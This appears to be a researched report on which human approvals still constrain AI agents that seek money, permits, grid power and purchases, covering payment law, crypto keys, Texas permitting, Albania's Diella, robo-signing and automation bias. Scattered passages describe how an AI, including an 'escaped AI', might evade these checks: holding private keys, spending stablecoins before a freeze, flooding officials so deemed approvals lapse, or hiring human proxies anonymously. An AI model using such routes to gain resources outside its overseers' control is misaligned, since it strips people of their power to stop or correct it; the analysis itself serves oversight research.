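American law treats an agent's mistake differently from a theft. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, normally protects consumers well if a stranger takes money from their bank account, but it makes an exception if the consumer gave someone the card or password. In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016) gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave him. She is fully liable for what he spends unless she has told her bank that he may no longer use the account.

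It is not completely clear whether this exception covers AI agents. As published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, it applies to a "person" who received the card or password from the consumer, and software is not a person. A bank would presumably answer that the company behind the agent is a person. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) regards it as largely settled between customers and banks that a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what follows.

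Credit cards give consumers more room to object. A payment counts as authorised even if the buyer only appeared to have authority, but the cardholder can still dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in practice. Card networks also set their own rules. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's new framework to 18 April. The framework makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish. American Express, by contrast, has promised to back purchases its cardholders make through registered agents.

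Suresh considers outright fraud reasonably well covered, since the bank that issued the card generally carries the risk if the agent authenticated properly. Disputes about misunderstood instructions are much harder. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight meeting all of its user's conditions, but with a one-hour connection in which she must clear customs and recheck her bags. The user would never have chosen that connection, but she hadn't told the agent to avoid it. Whether the company that supplied the agent should pay depends on what the user told the agent and what records exist.

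For an AI that ran a data centre, the rules on business payments would matter more. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company that gave an AI the means to pass the procedure would therefore usually bear the loss from any unauthorised payments the AI made. Its bank would have little financial reason to insist that a human approve each payment.

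Merchants have more reason to be wary, because they can lose both the goods and the money. They can turn an agent away even when it has a valid card, the user wants the purchase and the bank is ready to pay. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, according to Constantin. These companies may also want to keep direct contact with their customers. Other merchants may block agents by accident. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that retailers who built defences against automated buyers now have to distinguish the ones they want from the ones they don't.

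### Money that needs only a key

A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes to a particular customer, but no institution owes anyone a bitcoin balance, which is an entry in a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Moving the bitcoin requires a digital signature made with the secret key for that entry. The key is essentially a very large random number, and a program can generate one in a fraction of a second without registering it anywhere. The computers that maintain the ledger check only that the signature is valid, not whether a person or a program made it.

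An AI can hold crypto-assets without an account holder, a bank or a company. It would not legally own them, but it would have what Barzel calls an economic right, which would be only as strong as the AI's ability to keep the private key secret. The people who operate the AI's computers may be able to copy the key and move the money themselves, so an AI running on somebody else's servers would have fairly weak control over its assets.

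Spending can be just as automatic. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that revives the long-reserved but little-used web code "402 Payment Required". A website responds to an agent's request with a price. The agent sends a signed payment in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to match its value to a currency such as the dollar. The website then delivers the data or service. The payment settles at once, with no human involved and no right to reverse it.

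Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* warns that if agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong. Visa would like those payments to run through its own network, but the problem is real. It is also hard to count how many of these payments AI agents make, because a public ledger shows which addresses sent money to each other but usually not whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person holds the key to an address.

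### Where people come back in

An AI can avoid identity checks by holding crypto-assets, but it would face them when it sold those assets for ordinary money. The big exchanges that convert crypto-assets into bank deposits have to identify their customers much as banks do, because FATF extended its standards to crypto businesses in 2019. The exchange also needs a bank account to send the money to.

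An AI that holds tokens could avoid selling them if its suppliers accepted them directly. A business that sells data for a fraction of a cent may not care who is paying, and an anonymous buyer might also manage to rent some server time. It would struggle to buy a substation, though, and a power company would almost certainly care who its customer was. For example, a data centre that drew 100 megawatts around the clock, at $60 per megawatt-hour, would owe about $4.4 million a month. A supplier that delivers on that scale wants a contract with someone it can sue, and its accountants need an invoice with a customer's name on it.

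Stablecoins also have issuers, who can usually freeze the tokens. The program that records who holds the tokens typically includes a list of blocked addresses. Once an issuer adds an address to the list, nobody can move the tokens held at that address, even with the right key. Most issuers freeze tokens only when a court or the police request it, according to FBT Gibbons. The blockchain analysis firm AMLBot estimated that Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $3.3 billion of its tokens between 2023 and 2025, while its main rival, Circle, froze about $109 million. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order.

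Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. But its price moves sharply, so it is a poor way to hold money for next month's electricity bill.

Freezing a stablecoin address gives people less control than a bank's identity check does. A bank can refuse to open an account for a suspicious customer, but a stablecoin payment goes through unless somebody has already noticed the address and persuaded the issuer to block it. If the AI spends the tokens before the freeze, freezing its address will not recover them, and the supplier may already have delivered the servers.

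## Which permits, grid connections and purchases need a human decision?

A company that wants to build a large data centre in the United States needs approvals from local politicians, environmental and safety officials, and the electricity grid operator. AI can prepare the applications and do much of the analysis behind the decisions, but people still make most of the decisions. A few approvals take effect automatically if officials miss a deadline.

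### From farmland to electricity

In this hypothetical example, a developer plans a 300-megawatt data centre on farmland just inside the limits of a Texas city. It would use about as much electricity as 200,000 homes. The developer first buys an option on the land, which is the right to buy it later at a fixed price, so that it can abandon the purchase if another approval is refused. It requests a grid connection at about the same time, because that usually takes longest. The other steps overlap, and the times below are rough.

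| Step | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Land option, then purchase | The landowner | Weeks for the option, months to close |
| Rezoning from farmland to industry | The city council, after a hearing before its planning commission | 3 to 12 months |
| Plat (the map that divides the land into lots) | The planning commission or city staff | About 30 days |
| Wetlands permit, if the site has any | The US Army Corps of Engineers | 2 months for a minor project, a year or more for a major one |
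| Air permit for backup generators | The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality | Weeks to a year |
| Building permit | The city's building official | 1 to 6 months |
| Grid connection | The local transmission utility and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid | 2 to 5 years, including construction |
| Permission to occupy the building | The building official and fire marshal, after inspections | Days to weeks |

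Some of these officials are much freer to refuse than others. Rezoning is a political decision, and the council can vote no because residents dislike the project. If the owners of 20% of the land within 200 feet object in writing, Texas law requires three quarters of the council to approve the change. A building official, by contrast, has to issue the permit if the plans meet the code.

Software can take over the second kind of approval fairly easily, and for small projects it already has. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's SolarAPP+ program checks applications for rooftop solar panels against the building code and issues the permit at once. California requires its larger cities and counties to offer automated permits like these. An inspector still visits after the panels are installed. A data centre is far more complicated than a solar roof, but automating its building permit is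 mostly a technical problem, since the building official isn't supposed to exercise political judgement.

Two of the steps in the table don't strictly need a decision. If a Texas city fails to act on a plat within 30 days, the plat legally counts as approved. Many minor wetlands projects can go ahead if the Corps of Engineers doesn't reply within 45 days, with exceptions for matters such as endangered species. An official can still refuse in both cases, but she has to notice the application and act in time. An AI system that submitted thousands of applications at once could make that difficult.

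The applicant also needs people. A licensed engineer has to seal the structural and electrical plans, and states license only humans. Engineers may seal only work that they did or directly supervised. For the larger kinds of air permit, federal rules require a "responsible official" of the company, such as a vice-president or plant manager, to certify that the application is true and complete.

Moving the site a few miles can remove the most political step, the council vote to rezone the land. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a data centre outside the city limits would not need that vote, though it would still need electricity.

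### How a grid connection works

A grid operator can't simply plug in a customer the size of a small city. The procedure is similar for a power station and for a large user, though the rules come from different authorities:

1. The developer applies, giving the location, the number of megawatts and the date it wants power. It pays a fee and usually has to show that it controls the land.
2. The application joins a queue. For power stations, most grid operators now study applications in groups and favour developers who can show that they are ready to build.
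3. Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another line has failed, and whether voltage would stay stable after a fault.
4. The operator works out which upgrades the grid needs and who will pay for them.
5. The developer and the utility sign an interconnection agreement, and the developer puts up money as security.
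6. The utility builds the substation and lines, tests them and gives permission to switch on.

The studies in step 3 matter because data centres can disturb a grid in unusual ways. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage back down.

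Step 4 causes many of the delays. Suppose three projects of 300, 200 and 100 megawatts share a $60 million upgrade in proportion to their size, so they owe $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. If the largest withdraws and the other two still need the whole upgrade, their shares double to $40 million and $20 million. One of them may then withdraw too, and the engineers would have to start again.

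In its *Queued Up* report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of power stations and batteries waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024. That was nearly twice the capacity of all the country's existing power stations. Most of it will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was running by the end of 2024. Projects that started operating in 2023 had typically applied almost five years earlier.

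The queue of large users is just as inflated. By November 2025, ERCOT was tracking about 226 gigawatts of requests, mostly from data centres, although the highest demand it had ever served was about 85 gigawatts. Developers often ask for power at several sites and build at one. A long queue is poor evidence that officials are blocking projects, because many of the applicants aren't serious.

### Who sets the rules for large users?

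Large electricity users have traditionally dealt with their local utility under state rules. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to take charge of connecting large users directly to the transmission system.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or change them. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that the order stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) still publicly applauded the order. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection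 decision*.

PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, planned to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November PJM proposed studying large users and power stations together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users who bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). These proposals need FERC's approval to take effect.

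The dispute is largely about whether the federal government or the states may decide, and about who pays, so better software would not have settled much of it. FERC published a separate explainer, *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*, on the parts of its June orders that concern costs.

FERC has little authority over ERCOT's grid, which lies wholly within Texas. The state legislature set rules for new users of 75 megawatts or more in Senate Bill 6 (2025). The developer of the hypothetical data centre would have to pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that it controls the site, and disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state. To take power directly from an existing power station, it would generally need approval from the state's utility commission.

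The Texas law also gives people some control after the data centre opens. Large users that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in a grid emergency. ERCOT can order them to reduce their demand or run their backup generators when supplies are short. The utility keeps its control for as long as the data centre relies on the grid, whereas most of the approvals in the table give officials control only until they grant them.

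Developers have a reason to accept such terms. In the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, the electrical engineer Savalia (2026) argues that customers ready to adjust their demand will get power sooner. A data centre that can cut its use on the hottest afternoons may not have to wait for a new line.

### What AI can speed up

The approval process includes time for analysis, decisions and construction. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes for simplicity that these stages happen one after another.

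| | Today | AI does the studies instantly | Nobody has to approve anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 12 months | 0 | 12 months |
| Hearings, negotiations and sign-offs | 6 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Construction | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Total | 48 months | 36 months | 42 months |

On these numbers, completing the studies instantly would save a quarter of the time, while abolishing every approval would save only an eighth but would also remove every veto.

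There is good evidence that software can shorten the studies. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, tested a program from Pearl Street Technologies on a group of old applications. In 10 days, the program reproduced the first phase of a study that had originally taken 686 days, with broadly similar results. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the original period included waiting for data and correcting it. Pearl Street's program relies mainly on conventional power-flow calculations, so current AI models may be able to speed up other parts of the work, such as checking applications for errors. Google and PJM announced such a project in 2025, but PJM's proposal to FERC in November 2026 still allowed a year for the review.

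Permit agencies are using AI to prepare and check documents. The Department of Energy has funded PermitAI, tools that help officials search past environmental reviews and sort public comments. After its 2025 wildfires, Los Angeles adopted software to check house plans so that applicants could fix mistakes before an official saw them. Officials still make the decisions, but they may not keep reading what they approve.

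Some delays exist to give people time to respond. A Texas city has to publish notice of a zoning hearing at least 15 days in advance, and a major air permit normally comes with 30 days for public comment. AI can't shorten those periods unless somebody changes the rules. It may create more work for officials, because it makes objecting easier. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and to draft the objection letter.

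Construction depends on physical steps. Large transformers commonly take two years or more to arrive, and crews have to build the substation. Better AI could help with design and scheduling, but large time savings would have to come from factories and robots.

### Building a private power station

A developer can avoid most of the grid procedure by generating its own electricity, usually from gas. If the data centre never connects to the grid, it needs no place in the queue, no grid study and no interconnection agreement. Amazon's planned site in West Texas will reportedly work this way.

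The developer then needs a much larger air permit. Suppose its gas turbines emit one pound of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, per megawatt-hour. Running at 300 megawatts all year, they would produce

300 × 8,760 × 1 lb ≈ 2.6 million lb, or about 1,300 tons.

In areas with clean air, most simple gas turbines need the strictest federal construction permit once emissions reach 250 tons a year. The applicant must model the effect on local air and show that it is using the best available controls. The agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. If catalytic equipment removed 90% of the nitrogen oxides, emissions would fall to about 130 tons a year, and a simpler construction permit might be enough. The site would still be above the 100-ton threshold for a federal operating permit.

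The developer also needs a gas supplier, and perhaps a new pipeline, which requires its own approvals and agreements with landowners. With on-site generation, the developer therefore depends on a gas company instead of the utility, and the environmental agency has more to review.

Generating power on site also weakens enforcement. A utility can block a data centre by withholding power, but an environmental agency has to find unpermitted generators before it can act, as in New Jersey and Georgia. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for roughly a year, arguing that temporary turbines did not need a permit, before the county health department granted one for 15 of them in July 2025. The grid connection is probably the hardest approval for a data centre to ignore, but a private power station is a lawful way to do without it.

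### When voters say no

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

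Voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control, as Betz reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also lists pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Fear of a misaligned AI is not among these reasons. The votes still limit where AI companies can build, but a developer who offered cheap power and clean air might win over many of these voters.

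A vote is harder to get around than a signature. A company can replace a director who refuses to sign, and a developer can hire another engineer to seal its plans, but it can't replace a town's voters. The developer could try to persuade them, and AI might make that cheaper, but the campaign would have to be public and would face organised opponents.

A local vote can block a data centre in only one place. If a developer would accept any of 50 towns, and each independently has a 90% chance of rejecting it, the chance that all 50 refuse is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Real towns aren't independent, since a campaign that wins in one encourages others elsewhere, and some towns lack enough land or power. Even so, local refusals are more likely to move data centres than to stop them all.

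A statewide decision would be much harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas on the same day, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could meet to restrict them. James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion. These are campaign positions, and a state government can also make data centres easier to build by overriding local bans or creating special zones that require fewer approvals.

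### Who can buy things for the US government?

Purchases by private companies need much less human involvement. A company decides which manager must approve an order of a given size, so it can also let software give the approval, and the software's orders will usually bind the company.

Only a contracting officer can normally bind the US government to a contract, and only within limits set out in a written certificate called a warrant. A warrant might cover purchases up to $350,000 or have no upper limit. The official who appoints a contracting officer is supposed to consider the candidate's experience, training, judgement and character. Many other employees can make small purchases, generally up to $15,000, with a government payment card, but they also need written authority.

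Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), anyone who deals with the government has to find out whether its agent really has authority. An Idaho farmer asked a federal insurer's local agents whether it would cover spring wheat he was sowing on fields where winter wheat had failed, and they told him it would. The insurer's published regulations excluded such wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the court held by five votes to four that the government did not have to pay.

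A private insurer in the same position might well have lost, because a company is often bound by an employee who reasonably appears to have authority. The government gets more protection because it is spending public money, and the Constitution allows it to spend only what Congress has appropriated. An employee who could commit the government by mistake would in effect be spending money Congress never approved.

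If an AI agent at a federal agency emailed a supplier to order servers, the supplier would be taking a serious risk by shipping them, because an authorised official could approve the purchase afterwards but would not have to. Unlike the electricity company that supplied Mona's café in Stockholm, the supplier therefore has a strong reason to ask for a contracting officer's name.

The rule lets a contracting officer take responsibility for an automated purchasing system rather than consider every order. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts and other supplies for the US military, has for years used a system called PACE to compare suppliers' quotes and issue many smaller orders automatically. Contracting officers set the terms on which PACE runs and remain responsible for the process.

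### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania appears to have gone much further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and announced that decisions on public tenders would gradually move from the ministries to it. Diella had started in January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services.

The legal documents gave Diella, Albania's virtual minister, almost no authority, and no decree authorised it to award or sign a contract. President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees, on 12 and 15 September, appointing Prime Minister Edi Rama and his cabinet. The decrees made Rama responsible for Diella, an arrangement the opposition attacked, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*.

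Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees therefore remain in force.

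The government won because the court found that Diella's appointment had little legal effect. The court can review general legal rules, but it held that these passages affected only the prime minister and created no new powers. It can also review whether a minister was eligible for office, but it found no office-holder to examine. On the wider issue, it held that using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, in the words of Albanian Daily News' summary. According to the court's announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), this follows from the rule of law.

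The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the reasoning describes Diella as a computer program that is used to process data in public purchasing, has no legal capacity, and is neither a minister nor a ministry. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages. Under the majority's reading, the officials who awarded and signed public contracts before Diella's appointment still have the power to do so.

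Diella's practical role also seems to have been small so far. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a Media and Information Agency page that cites procurement figures for 2025, reproduces a speech in which Rama said the government was ready to start work on a new electronic purchasing system. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. In its introduction to the speech, the agency says technology will support every stage but humans will still make the decisions.

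The government has been less consistent about its plans. 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that the prime minister wants a purchasing process run entirely through AI. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised AI would come into use that autumn, but the government's own account, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the autumn of the following year as the target.

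People build and maintain Diella, which Rama promotes on the grounds that software doesn't take bribes. In December 2025 prosecutors had the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, placed under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated public tenders (Tirana Times, 2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* describes the seizure of more than €40 million in assets and alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The accusations are unproven and concern the agency's own tenders, not anything Diella did.

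An official who rigs a tender today leaves her name on the award. If Diella did come to evaluate bids, anyone who could change its instructions could favour a bidder without signing anything. Albania has few rules for holding that person accountable, because its AI guidance is not binding and provides no mechanism for oversight or liability, according to two Albanian civil-society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025).

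## Does a human proxy keep any control?

Albanian officials still sign public contracts, but if Diella began evaluating the bids, signing might be their only remaining task. They would then be proxies, providing the required human signature for a system that had already made the decision. A proxy can refuse to sign, but people who sign in bulk for somebody else seldom seem to, and their employer can often find another signer if they do.

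### Agents, attorneys and nominees

Under the law of agency, one person (the agent) can make a contract that binds another (the principal). The agent has to follow the principal's instructions, take reasonable care and put the principal's interests first. An employee who signs her company's electricity contract with proper authority doesn't have to pay the bill herself.

A principal doesn't have to sign personally. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), a US Justice Department opinion written for the White House, traces this rule to English cases from the early 1600s. But several early American courts held that an agent who signed in his own name instead of his principal's was personally liable.

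A power of attorney is a document that gives an agent this authority, for a single sale or for nearly all of someone's affairs. The person who grants it can usually revoke it at any time. An agent generally can't delegate her decisions to somebody else without permission, so an agent who signed whatever an AI recommended might be breaching her duties.

An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't be a principal. A human who signs on its instructions normally acts for a company instead, as Andon Labs' staff did in San Francisco, where the company was the legal employer. If there is no company, the proxy may have to pay. In the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), three men ordered wine for a hotel company they had not yet formed. The company collapsed before paying, and the court made the men pay. Someone who leased servers on behalf of an escaped AI could expect similar treatment.

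A nominee director sits on a company's board on someone else's behalf, often for a fee. In Britain she has the same duties as any other director, and showing that she did nothing is unlikely to protect her from liability. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), a managing director had stolen tens of millions of pounds from his company while his two sisters, who were also directors, took no part in running it. They knew he had been convicted of dishonesty before and had not warned anyone. The Court of Appeal held them liable for much of the loss. A British company can't exempt its directors from this kind of liability, but it can buy them insurance.

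Despite these risks, some people have become nominees for a great many companies. In a 1998 review for the British government, Andrew Edwards reported that three residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 directorships each. A director of 2,000 companies who works 2,000 hours a year has one hour a year for each. Some nominees also sign an undated resignation letter when they take the job, so the client can remove them at any time.

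### Ten thousand affidavits a month

The best evidence on mass signing comes from American mortgage lenders after the housing crash of 2007 and 2008. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, banks had to go to court to foreclose on a home. The bank usually supplied an affidavit in which an employee swore before a notary that she had personal knowledge of the loan and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases on the documents alone, without a trial.

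The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* defines robo-signing as having a small number of people sign a large number of foreclosure documents. Homeowners' lawyers questioned some of the signers under oath in 2010. Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000, without checking them, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". She had also signed for other companies under powers of attorney.

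The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) insured many of these loans, and its auditors investigated the five largest lenders involved. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found that most signers checked only that the bank had typed their names correctly. Wells Fargo had made some of them "vice president of loan documentation", a title whose only duty was signing. One signer had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Notaries were supposed to watch each signature, but they stamped documents without seeing anyone sign, and some stamped documents before anyone had signed them.

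Other figures come from Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* and American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*, which both draw on HUD's findings. More come from the Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*, which concerns DocX, a company lenders hired to prepare documents.

| Signer | Documents |
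|---|---|
| Jeffrey Stephan, GMAC | 400 a day |
| Some Wells Fargo signers | Up to 600 a day |
| Some Wells Fargo notaries | Up to 1,000 a day |
| A Bank of America manager | 67,908 in two years |
| A Bank of America official | About 8,800 a month in July and August 2010 |
| Some temporary workers at DocX | Thousands a day |

At 400 documents a day, Stephan would have had 72 seconds for each if he worked eight hours without a break. Bank of America expected some staff to process as many as 50 an hour, the same pace.

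One manager at Wells Fargo tried to restore the check by having her staff read and verify each affidavit before signing it. She planned to do this for two weeks to show that the department needed more people. Within days, senior management noticed the backlog and told her to go back to signing without reading. Other signers had raised concerns too. The bank had already cut the time allowed for each affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2 days.

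The banks may also have chosen signers who were unlikely to object. Some couldn't define "affidavit", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts*. Peter Ticktin, a lawyer who represented 3,000 homeowners, told the paper that the companies "hired people who would never question authority". He wasn't neutral, but his account fits what HUD's auditors found.

The banks maintained that they had not foreclosed on anyone wrongly. But the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found that some of the debts in documents at Bank of America and Chase were miscalculated or had no supporting evidence. A signer who checked the sums would have caught some of these errors.

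In February 2012, the five lenders reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. According to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), $20 billion was for relief to borrowers and $5 billion was cash for the federal and state governments, including $1.5 billion for people who had lost their homes. The settlement required signers to review reliable evidence of the default themselves, and an independent monitor could impose penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. DocX's chief executive, Lorraine Brown, went to prison for five years over more than a million falsely signed documents. DocX's parent company agreed to pay $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. to Pay $35 Million*.

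Each signer could still refuse, just as a person whose approval time is cut from 30 minutes to five seconds still formally has a veto. The signatures did very little to stop bad foreclosures, but they were useful afterwards because a named person had sworn to something false. Lawyers could question her under oath, and the government could pursue the bank. If software had filed the claims without any affidavit, the homeowners' lawyers would have found it harder to show that nobody had checked them.

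### The president's autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2005 that a president can sign a bill by telling a subordinate to use one, for instance if he is away from Washington and the government is about to shut down. It emphasised that he can delegate the physical act of signing but not the decision to approve the bill. In 2011, while in France, Barack Obama became the first president to sign a bill by autopen.

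In March 2025, President Trump declared on social media that a batch of Joe Biden's pardons was "VOID, VACANT, AND OF NO FURTHER FORCE OR EFFECT", as the Pacific Research Institute recounts. He alleged that Biden had not known about them, and in June he ordered an investigation. Biden told the New York Times in July that he had made the decisions. For the largest groups, he had approved the criteria and left his staff to apply them to individual names.

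The 2005 opinion concerned bills. Pardons need even less formality, and a federal appeals court said in 2024 that a pardon doesn't have to be in writing. So the use of an autopen seems legally unimportant. The disagreement is over whether Biden made the decisions, and an autopen signature can't settle that because it looks the same either way. Choosing criteria for pardons is still a decision, though it is more like setting a spending limit for an AI agent than approving each purchase.

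Internal emails later showed Justice Department officials scrambling to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the usual vetting office (Schemmel, 2026, *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*). That suggests poor preparation, but it doesn't show that Biden failed to approve the grants. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites a source who said prosecutors dropped the case because they could find no legal basis for it. The department indicated in March 2026 that it was still investigating (Oliver, 2026, *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use*).

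If a company's rules let a manager delegate her signature but require her to make the decisions herself, an AI could apply the signature to thousands of orders. The signatures wouldn't show whether she had decided anything, so an auditor would need to check other records, such as emails or meeting notes.

### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The robo-signers didn't read what they signed, but controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, involve people who do look at the material in front of them.

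In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor several gauges in a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments showed that it was wrong.

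Professionals make such mistakes too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

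Every radiologist in that study saw suggestions, so it can't show how they would have done alone. In *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review*, Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled several studies of medical decision aids that compared decisions made with and without advice. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a much smaller effect than one might expect from the mammography figures, presumably because people would have got some of the harder cases wrong anyway.

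In a later experiment by Skitka's team, students made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Two-person crews, however, missed problems and followed bad advice about as often as people working alone. A rule that requires two signatures may therefore add little if both signers rely on the same software.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that where the AI alone did better than the human alone, combining them tended to produce worse results than the AI by itself. A company could cite this as a good reason to discourage its signers from overruling the software. But the experiments mostly measured accuracy on tasks with agreed answers, so they don't show what the company should do if the AI is pursuing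 a goal that nobody there wants. A signer who has learned never to interfere would be of little use in that case.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human in an automated system may end up absorbing the blame for its failures. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver, except that the nearest operator's blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

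In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was clearly at fault, but her job was to watch a system that rarely required her to act, and the flying experiments suggest people do this badly.

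A paid signer could easily become a moral crumple zone, since the company may be paying for somebody to blame. But blame can also reach the people in charge. In the DocX case, federal prosecutors sent the executive who had set up the scheme to prison, and the settlement made the banks pay. This is more likely if investigators can find the people responsible, which would be difficult if an AI had hired the signer through an anonymous account.

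### Renting a human

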